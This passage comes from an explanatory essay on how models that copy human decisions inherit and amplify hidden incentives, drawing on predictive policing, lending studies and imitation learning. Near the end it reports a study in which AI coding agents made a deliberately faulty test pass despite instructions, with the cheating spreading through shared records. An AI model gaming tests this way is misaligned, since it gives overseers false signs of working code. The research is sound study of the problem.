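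They correct for this by discarding some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the department ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Over 1,000 days, the officer would discover about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The department would keep 9 from A and 9.9 from B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to data for a simulation of PredPol, once the most widely used predictive policing software in the US. The forecasts then fluctuated around the correct share.

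Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. That simulation predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate.

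The correction has a similar weakness, because it assumes officers discover crimes at the true rate. An officer with a ticket quota may write the same number of tickets in any neighborhood. The two neighborhoods would then seem to have equal crime, and the corrected urn would settle on equal patrols even if B had twice as much crime as A.

### Simulated patrols in Oakland and Baltimore

The best-known evidence for the loop comes from *To predict and serve?*, in which Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was far more evenly spread across the city. If police had followed the algorithm's predictions for each day of 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about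 twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

This shows that the algorithm reproduced an existing bias. Lum and Isaac compared its targets with estimated drug use, not with the patrols of Oakland's officers, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the algorithm was more biased than the officers.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded in targeted places, reasoning that officers with an incentive to be productive would look for more arrests wherever they were sent. The algorithm then predicted a growing difference in crime between those places and the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, as nobody had measured how many extra crimes a targeted patrol would record.

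Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Another objection was that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. The company told Mic that it left drug crimes out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crimes because health surveys measured drug use independently of the police. The Markup (2021) pointed out that their study also used no forecasts that police had actually received.

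A randomized trial in Los Angeles came closer to comparing an algorithm with people. Police patrolled places chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, and Semsar and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. The trial didn't examine the effects of relying on the algorithm for a long time, which is when a feedback loop would matter.

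Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older practice of sending officers to places with many recorded crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become less fair than hot spots policing in a longer simulation. In some cases, the software sent too many officers to white neighborhoods, so the results from Oakland don't apply to every city.

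### What became of the software

For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters at The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so patrols sent in response to them could not have prevented the predicted crimes.

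The software made about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most were bound to be wrong. Many crimes also go unreported, so some forecasts counted as wrong may have been right. The Markup had no human forecasts for comparison, so we can't tell whether officers would have done better.

Field trials haven't settled whether such software reduces crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* cites a 2015 study in which PredPol outperformed crime analysts' maps and modestly reduced crime, although several of the study's authors had a financial stake in the company. A randomized trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of forecasts about places and found that only six met its strictest standard.

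Many departments have stopped using the software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company shut down at the end of 2023. Hagerstown, Maryland, canceled a system in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had distorted the forecasts, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US defense lawyers' association NACDL.

Systems that score people have also fared badly. Chicago ended its list of likely shooters and victims in 2019. An evaluation of the first version had found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. In 2024, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, paid $105,000 to settle a lawsuit over repeated visits to people its algorithm had flagged, and admitted violating their constitutional rights. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behavior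 by profiling individuals.

But police still make predictions. The R Street Institute describes a shift from stand-alone products toward broader systems that combine forecasts with cameras and other data. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units were analyzing people's financial records and passing the results to local police, who then stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A model trained on those stops would learn whom the units had singled out. Training it on what the searches found instead could teach it whether the units had been right.

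The British government has created PoliceAI, a £75 million body to help 43 police forces adopt AI tools. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported that the body could free up 3,000 officers for frontline work. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess investigated an earlier program at Avon and Somerset Police, which had built at least 23 predictive models. Fewer than one in ten people flagged by its burglary model went on to offend, though the force says it never used that model. In 2025 data, another model, for managing known offenders, identified only a third of those who offended, and a quarter of the people it flagged did not offend.

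By June 2023, Bristol City Council had stopped using two of the force's models, which scored children's risk of exploitation. Staff had complained that the scores missed children they knew to be at risk. When outside reviewers tried to test the models, they could not find the source code or a list of the variables the models used.

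## Whether the incentive is on record, and the evidence from credit

A missing list of variables is a serious gap, because what a model learns from people under pressure depends on whether its data contain any sign of that pressure. At the loan office, that sign would be the date. Lending is a good case to study because economists have measured how loan officers' decisions change with their pay.

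### What happens when a bank pays for volume

In 2005, a large US bank tried a new pay scheme on about half of the officers who handled small-business loans in its New England division. These officers gave up a fifth of their salary for a bonus that depended mainly on how much they lent and partly on how quickly they decided. The bank hoped they would seek out new customers. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares them with the officers who stayed on a fixed salary, using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005.

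The officers in the pilot made 31% more loans than salaried officers, and the loans were 15% larger, but they didn't bring in detectably more or better applications. About 17% of the amounts they approved were higher than the customer had requested, compared with about 3.5% for salaried officers. Within a year, 5.2% of the pilot officers' loans were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% of the salaried officers' loans. The bank ended the pilot in early 2006.

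The borrowers looked no worse on paper than before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had started ignoring unfavorable soft information, which officers learn from interviewing a customer and can't get from a credit score. Credit scores had nearly twice as much weight in the pilot officers' approvals as in the other officers', while the officers' own risk ratings had about a third as much. The files would give a model trained on them the credit scores but not the doubts that the officers had ignored.

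The bank chose officers for the pilot whose personnel records were on one of its two old computer systems, rather than assigning officers at random. The two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004, so an earlier difference between them probably doesn't explain the results.

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) randomized the pay schemes of 206 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers made 14,369 decisions on real past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. Officers on this scheme approved 71% of applications. When the scheme instead rewarded every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid, the approval rate rose by about eight percentage points.

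An officer who cared only about the money would have approved everything, so concern for their reputation probably kept many officers from doing so. A third scheme, which penalized defaults, made officers 11 points less likely to approve bad loans and hardly reduced their lending overall.

The officers also rated each applicant's credit quality. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, but officers rewarded for approvals still gave higher ones, by 0.16 standard deviations in the main results and up to 0.3 according to the paper's introduction. The rating is one of the few things on record that might show the officer's doubts, and the incentive pushed it in the same direction as the decision. To anyone training a model on such files, the extra approvals would look as though better applicants had earned them.

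### Mortgages at the end of the month

In ordinary mortgage lending, the pressure on loan officers rises toward the end of the month. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, found that officers at a US bank greatly increased their output as each month ended, when the bank checked whether they had met a minimum quota. They processed files faster and approved some marginal ones. Borrowers were more likely to fall behind on loans made on the last working day. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) reports a similar pattern at an international bank, where officers changed their behavior more as the monthly bonus payments approached.

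The same pressure can also reduce a bias. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, studied US mortgage records from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived steadily, but about half of mortgages closed in the last week of the month. In the first week, lenders approved Black applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than white applicants with similar finances and the same recommendation from automated underwriting software. By the last week, the gap was about zero.

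The gap narrowed more, by 3 to 3.3 points, among officers who had made fewer loans than most of their colleagues the month before, which suggests that pressure to lend was part of the cause. In survey data, Black applicants more often had to refile paperwork or resolve credit errors, and the gap may have narrowed because an officer who needs another loan has more reason to help with such problems. In older data, loans made to Black borrowers in the last week were relatively less likely to default, so officers do not seem to have met their quotas by approving unsound applications from Black borrowers.

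The records give the date a mortgage closed, not the date the lender approved it. Borrowers also have their own reasons to close at the end of a month, such as paying less interest in advance. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that these reasons explain less than half of the narrowing.

Suppose a lender trained a model to copy these decisions, and the model could infer race from other details in the files. If the files included the date of each decision, the model could learn that the gap exists early in the month and disappears later. Otherwise, it would learn an average gap and apply it all month. Giacoletti and colleagues got the exact dates from a confidential version of the federal mortgage data, so not everyone who trains a model on mortgage records will have them.

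### The loan office with and without a date

The officers at the hypothetical branch approved 45% of borderline applications for nine weeks and 95% for the last four, or about 60% overall. Suppose that a model can't tell these files apart, except by the week if someone includes the date. The outcome then depends on the date and on how the bank turns the model's probabilities into decisions:

| Who decides | Weeks 1–9 | Weeks 10–13 | Whole quarter |
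| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | 45% | 95% | 60% |
| Copy without the date, sampling | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy without the date, threshold rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with the date, sampling | 45% | 95% | 60% |
| Copy with the date, threshold rule | 0% | 100% | 31% |

Under the threshold rule, the copy continues a four-week habit permanently if the date is left out. If the date is included, the copy approves only the 400 applications (31% of the 1,300) that arrive during the push.

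The target raises the dated copy's approval rate by 31 points, about twice its effect on the officers, because a copy with a threshold rule would have approved nobody without the target. The dated copy therefore exaggerates the effect of the officers' incentive, even though it makes fewer loans than they do. An auditor who compared the totals would call it stricter than the officers.

A copy that samples its decisions avoids the exaggeration, but without the date it still gets the timing wrong. It approves the right number of loans over the quarter, but makes about 140 of those approvals in the first nine weeks instead of the last four.

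The undated copy with a threshold rule is also very sensitive to the officers' approval rate in the last four weeks. If they had approved 62% of applications in those weeks, the pooled rate would be just over 50% and the copy would approve every borderline file all year. At 61%, it would be just under 50% and the copy would decline them all.

Including the date also has limits, because the model learns which weeks had more approvals but not why. If head office dropped the target, the dated copy would still approve everything from week ten. A bank that knew about the push could train only on the first nine weeks, or have the model treat every file as if it arrived in week five. Either would remove the target's influence, but the bank would also have to give up the threshold rule to keep the officers' usual 45% approval rate.

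Deleting the date does not always hide the season either. A model may be able to work it out from other fields, because application numbers rise through the year and interest rates change from month to month.

The 2005 pilot also shows a difficulty for models that predict default. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted one to loans from 2004, when all the officers had a fixed salary. In 2005, it still predicted which of the salaried officers' loans would default, but it failed for the officers on volume pay. It failed mainly on loans larger than the customer had requested, which had been rare before the pilot. Adding a variable for the officer's pay scheme would not have helped, because all the officers were paid the same way in 2004, and a model needs records made both with and without an incentive to learn its effect.

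### A lender accused of copying its staff

In 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending. The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Attorney General's Office, sets out the state's allegations, which Earnest denied.

According to the state, Earnest used models to recommend whether to make a loan and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. Its guidance listed many factors over five pages without explaining how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar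 finances got different outcomes.

The state alleged that Earnest trained its model for refinancing student loans on arbitrary, discretionary human selections of variables, with no firm procedure for deciding whether they would predict default. The model began as a scorecard, and people chose both its variables and their weights. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest designed another model, for a student loan product it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions.

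In its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Attorney General's Office said that Earnest had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The settlement states more specifically that people chose the refinancing model's variables, which is different from training a model on which applicants they approved. The allegation about the later model is closer to behavioral cloning.

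The state also criticized the recorded reasons for declining applications. Employees had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu, and if the real one wasn't listed, they chose another. A model trained on that field to explain refusals would learn some false explanations.

The case is an example of alleged copying, but it doesn't measure amplification, because the settlement gives no approval rates for underwriters and models judging the same applicants. The settlement also doesn't mention sales targets or bonuses, so it leaves open whether an incentive influenced the exceptions. It now requires Earnest to record each model prediction, how the company used it, the decision and the price, and to keep the repayment history of loans that applicants accept. An examiner could use these records to see when staff depart from a model's recommendation, but not to find out whether rejected applicants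 would have repaid.

### A lender that approved everyone for a month

An Asian microlending platform approved every applicant for one month, which showed whether the people it would normally reject would repay. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, used this period to test what models inherit from the platform's evaluators, who normally decided on applications by hand. They found that models trained on the evaluators' data inherited a bias in favor of women but generally reduced it.

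An earlier version of the study, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, gives the details. The loans averaged about $450, and the main data covered 311,200 applications over 33 months. The researchers described the value an evaluator puts on approving a loan as

z·[p·a − (1 − p)·b] − c + ε

where p is the chance that the evaluator thinks the borrower will repay, a is the profit if so, b is the loss if not, and z is the weight on money. ε is random variation, and c is a penalty that applies only to men. A positive c is a bias of taste, because it counts against men even when the expected profit is the same. A bias of belief works through p, if evaluators expect a man to be a worse borrower than a woman with the same details. The researchers could separate the two because many people applied repeatedly. Evaluators can correct a mistaken belief after seeing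 how someone repays, but the taste remains.

They found both biases. To measure the effect, they took the applicants who would repay and compared the share of women approved with the share of men approved:

| Who decides | Women's advantage among applicants who would repay |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators | 9.7 points |
| Evaluators without either bias | 2.5 points |
| Model trained on repayment of loans the evaluators approved | 7.5 points |
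| The same kind of model, trained after removing both biases | 5.6 points |

The model reduced the evaluators' bias by about a quarter, and its decisions earned about 11% more expected profit. Removing both human biases from the training data reduced the model's bias toward women by only another 1.9 points, so most of that bias had some other source. Possibly, women on the platform repaid more reliably, which a model trained to predict repayment would learn.

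This result doesn't quite fit the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described for police searches. Under bias reversal, removing the evaluators' bias should have made the model favor women more, but the model favored them less. Perhaps these evaluators knew little that wasn't in the records, since they worked mostly from the application and past repayments.

The figures for the evaluators are simulated, because nobody screened applicants during the month when the platform approved everyone. The researchers also had to estimate how some rejected applicants would have repaid, by matching them with similar people from that month. The models learned from repayment, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a model trained to copy the evaluators' approvals.

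### Unequal prices from an automated lender

A lending model can also treat groups differently without copying anyone's bias. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software alone made all the approval and pricing decisions.

The audit compared the profits on loans to different groups, which should be similar if a lender's interest rates accurately reflect risk. A group whose loans earn less has probably received favorable interest rates. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%.

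The lender had not intended this. It aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, and its average targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. Coots and colleagues also simulated every approved applicant taking the first offer. Similar gaps remained, so differences in how people shop for loans don't seem to explain them.

The most likely cause was miscalibration, meaning predicted default rates differed from actual ones. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. At any interest rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's model made the same errors.

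The audit covers only the prices of loans that the platform made, not its refusals, and it relies on race and gender inferred from names and addresses. But it shows why a disparity in a model's decisions doesn't prove that the model learned it from biased staff.

Race and gender had the same role here as the date at the loan office. The lender's model did not use them, so people with the same financial details got the same prediction even if their groups repaid at different rates. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their own model, its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. Its score for ranking borrowers by risk rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lender that checked only this score would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A bank can add the date to its records, but US fair-lending law bars lenders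 from using race or gender in these models.

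## Whether a small tendency grows as the model acts on its own earlier behavior

A small tendency has more chances to grow when a model has to respond to the results of its own earlier actions. When a car drifts toward the shoulder, the view of the road changes a second later, and a programmer builds each function on the ones before it. A lending model doesn't have this problem, because misjudging one application doesn't change the next applicant's file.

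### One mistake leads to another

Suppose a model copies a human driver over 100 steps, has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the driver would do, and never recovers from a departure. The chance that it is off course is 1% at the first step, about 2% at the second and 63% at the last. On average, it is off course for 37 of the 100 steps. If a mistake at one step had no effect on the others, the average would be 1.

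Small errors can grow as a model acts on its own earlier behavior, which researchers call compounding error. If a human driver stays on the road, the demonstrations show little about how to recover from the shoulder, so a model that drifts there has little to copy. The number of wrong steps therefore grows faster than the length of the task. A model that has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step, and never recovers, averages 11 wrong steps out of 50 but 114 out of 200.

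*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on a limit that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the model's chance of choosing a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator encounters. The chance that the model departs from the demonstrator's behavior at some point is at most εT, and a departure can spoil at most T steps. If the penalty for each step ranges from 0 to 1, the model's total penalty is therefore, on average, at most εT² higher than the demonstrator's. With an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is 10, and a model that never recovers from its first departure averages about 5 wrong steps. A firm that tests its model on demonstrations held back from training measures only ε, so it could approve a model that soon departs from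 the demonstrator's behavior.

Compounding errors can push a model's behavior in any direction. A model that copies drivers who tend to speed might end up driving too fast, driving too slowly or leaving the road. It exaggerates the drivers' tendency to speed only if its errors are mostly toward driving faster.

### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The model first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then does the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat.

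The limit on the extra cost then becomes roughly uTε, where ε is measured in the situations that the copies get into, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. A good driver can usually steer back onto the road within a few steps, so u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T². If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger no longer guarantees an improvement.

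Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person demonstrating how to steer. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program was the demonstrator, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so it had never shown what to do when standing right next to one.

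DAgger brings the copy closer to the demonstrator, including what the demonstrator does for unstated reasons. But the demonstrator may not have those reasons while labeling. A loan officer who labels files for an engineer gets no credit toward a quarterly target, so the approval rate in the labels might be closer to the usual 45% than to the 95% of the last four weeks. It might also differ from both, since Treiman and colleagues found that people made different choices when they knew an AI would learn from them.

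### When the length of the task stops mattering

The 100-step example treats the 1% as fixed, but longer demonstrations also give a model more to learn from. Suppose a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. A model that departs from this 1% of the time assigns a 100-step demonstration a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. It assigns 20 such demonstrations a probability of about two in a billion, while a perfect copy would assign them a probability of 1. Maximum likelihood training will therefore favor a better model over the flawed one if it can find one.

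Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a general version of this. They studied behavioral cloning that maximizes the sum of logarithms, as in the loan office formula, and assumed that some setting of the model's parameters matches the demonstrator exactly. If the total reward stays within a fixed range and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the task's length. If each step carries its own reward, the number grows in proportion to the length, provided the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. DAgger has no general advantage over plain copying under these conditions, although Foster and colleagues expect it often helps in practice.

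Researchers trained models to imitate AI players on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. Making the tasks longer did not make the models perform worse relative to the players they imitated.

The result is weaker for people, who are less consistent than those players. Foster and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's actions vary at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length of the task, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

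Errors can also grow with the length of the task if no setting of the model's parameters matches the demonstrator, a problem called misspecification. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the trained model with the best one training could have found, using a standard distance between the sequences a model produces and the demonstrator's. In some problems, the trained model's squared distance is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Changing the loss can keep the factor from growing faster than that, but no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better in general. Other methods could avoid the growth in principle, but for one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm comes close to removing it, assuming a standard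 conjecture from cryptography.

One example of misspecification is a demonstrator who acts on the full history while the model sees only the present. A loan officer who is eight approvals short of a target is such a demonstrator. Tacit incentives therefore tend to create conditions in which copying errors can grow with the length of a task.

But hidden information can also make the copy's behavior weaker than the demonstrator's. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved that a copy averages the demonstrator's behavior over whatever only the demonstrator could see. In their example, a corridor has a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there, while the copy can see only the squares next to it. Half the demonstrations go left and half go right, so the copy picks a direction at random at each step until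 it can see one of the ends.

If each end is 10 steps away, the demonstrator needs 10 steps and the copy about 91. A sensible walker with the copy's limited view would choose one direction, turn around if it was wrong, and need 19 steps on average. The copy is far slower than its limited view requires because it doesn't keep to one direction as the demonstrator did.

### Cars that never start again

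Giving a model more information can make it a worse imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the demonstrations, the light is nearly always on when the driver is braking, so a model whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This model predicts the recorded driving very well. On the road, however, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model may not brake for a pedestrian. A model trained without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

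De Haan and colleagues produced the same confusion in several simple control tasks and video games by giving the model its previous action as an input. Models with this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never did. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's moves better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and co-authors trained driving models in a realistic video game. The model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

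Their solution was to train one model that could work with any subset of the inputs, then try different subsets in the task and keep what worked. This usually took tens of attempts. But the method needs a score for the task, and a score such as loan volume could reintroduce the unstated incentive.

A later paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), calls the version with the previous action the copycat problem. A particularly persistent form of it occurs in driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained models on up to 100 hours of simulated driving. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light stays stopped for most of the moments that follow, so the models learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped and never started again, which Codevilla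 and colleagues call the inertia problem.

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a light and the simulator records ten moments a second. A model that uses only the car's speed and predicts that a stopped car will stay stopped is right 299 times out of 300. If the model always takes the most likely action, the car never starts moving. Sampling actions instead would make it start after about 30 seconds on average, whatever the color of the light.

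The share of test drives that failed because the car stayed still rose with the hours of training data, and most of the best overall results came from 10 hours rather than 50 or 100. The extra hours repeated common situations without adding enough variety.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely more on visual cues such as traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

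The demonstrator was a program that always obeyed traffic rules and had no quota or bonus. The models exaggerated its ordinary waiting at lights into a much stronger habit. This kind of exaggeration doesn't require an unstated incentive, but such an incentive can supply the misleading cue.

Suppose the model at the loan office can see its previous decision on a borderline file but not the date. In the officers' records, an approval is a sign that the end-of-quarter push may be on. Officers approved 69% of borderline files that came right after an approval and 47% of those that came right after a refusal. If the model approves a file whenever it predicts a chance of approval above one half, it approves every file after an approval and declines every file after a refusal, so it repeats its first decision forever. On the officers' records, it would still match slightly more decisions than a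 model that can't see the previous decision, 63% instead of 60%. A model that sampled its decisions from its predicted probabilities would approve about 60% of borderline files in the long run, as the officers did.

### Buggy code that leads to more buggy code

A language model's input also includes its own earlier behavior. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far, whoever wrote it. Unlike the brake light, earlier text often helps predict what a person would write next. For example, a programmer who has just made several mistakes will probably make more.

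Suppose half of all programmers are careless and put a bug in 20% of their functions, while the other half are careful and do so in 2%. Without any context, a model that imitates them perfectly puts a bug in 11% of its functions. After one buggy function, the author is probably careless, so the model's rate rises to 18%. More bugs push the rate toward 20% but never past it. If the model writes many programs from scratch, some will look careless and others careful, but the average stays at 11%. If a user supplies buggy code, however, the model will usually continue it as a careless programmer would.

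*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python, wrote more bugs after seeing buggy code. The researchers gave Codex examples of either good code or code with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, and told it to write correct code. Its results after the good examples showed that it was capable of writing better code than it wrote after the buggy ones. The researchers doubted that the buggy code was simply too unfamiliar, because Codex had trained on public GitHub code that contained plenty of similar mistakes.

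Larger models wrote more correct code with both good and buggy prompts, but the gap between the two widened. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the wider gap to unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model predicts the data more accurately by continuing the pattern. In the example of the two kinds of programmer, a model too weak to detect a bug would stay at 11% whatever code came before.

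*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a much larger drop, though with a different main cause. Models correctly completed 41% to 55% of partly written programs when the existing code was sound, but at most 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They did better, at 4% to 9%, when they started over without the existing code. In 90% of the cases examined, though, the bug did not change the models' usual completions, so the models were continuing as if the code were sound rather than writing worse code to match it.

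These models are several generations old. More recently, *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models still tended to reproduce known bugs rather than the fixes, even though their training data contained more of the fixes. This result concerns what models retain from training, not how they respond to a buggy prompt.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A newer experiment with recent models studied deliberate cheating instead of accidental bugs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could also submit honest code that failed. Vaid counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass.

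Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three |
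| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate came mainly from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. The sentence creates an incentive to cheat, much as a manager does by forbidding shortcuts but checking only the test results.

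The closest result to a model following its own past comes from a version in which Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 then cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat was presented as a teammate's. An agent's own record therefore influenced it strongly, but slightly less than a teammate's did.

Agents may copy a cheat because a label marking it as accepted makes it look permitted, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But 34% of agents still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Among agents working alone, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60 when they saw a successful cheat with no label or author.

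Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread from one agent to others.

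The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid didn't test human programmers, so the study doesn't show whether the other models copy cheating more readily than people would.

The agents were imitating examples in their context, and the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not, but only within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with just the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid says it is an open question whether a cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set.

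### Training on the model's own output

A firm that retrains a model on its work records will eventually train it partly on the model's own decisions. Predictive policing had a similar feedback loop, in which the forecasts determined which crimes police would discover. The firm's model doesn't change which cases arrive, but it supplies some of the answers used in retraining.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this makes a lean grow. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels another k, and a new model trains on all the data so far. Suppose that a model leans at most δ further than the data it learned from, and that people's labels keep the same lean as at the start. Let x be how much further the model leans than people do. In the long run, a share k/(m + k) of the data has the extra lean x and the rest has none, so the largest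 value at which x can settle is

x = δ + x·k/(m + k), which gives x = δ·(m + k)/m

The extra lean can reach at most 2δ if the model labels half of the new data, and at most 5δ if it labels 80%. If people stop contributing, there is no limit. Taori and Hashimoto's proof also requires that δ does not increase as the data grow.

The size of δ depends mostly on how the model turns its probabilities into answers. It is close to zero if the model samples from well-fitted probabilities, but it can be large if the model always picks the most likely label, as the bank's model does under a threshold rule.

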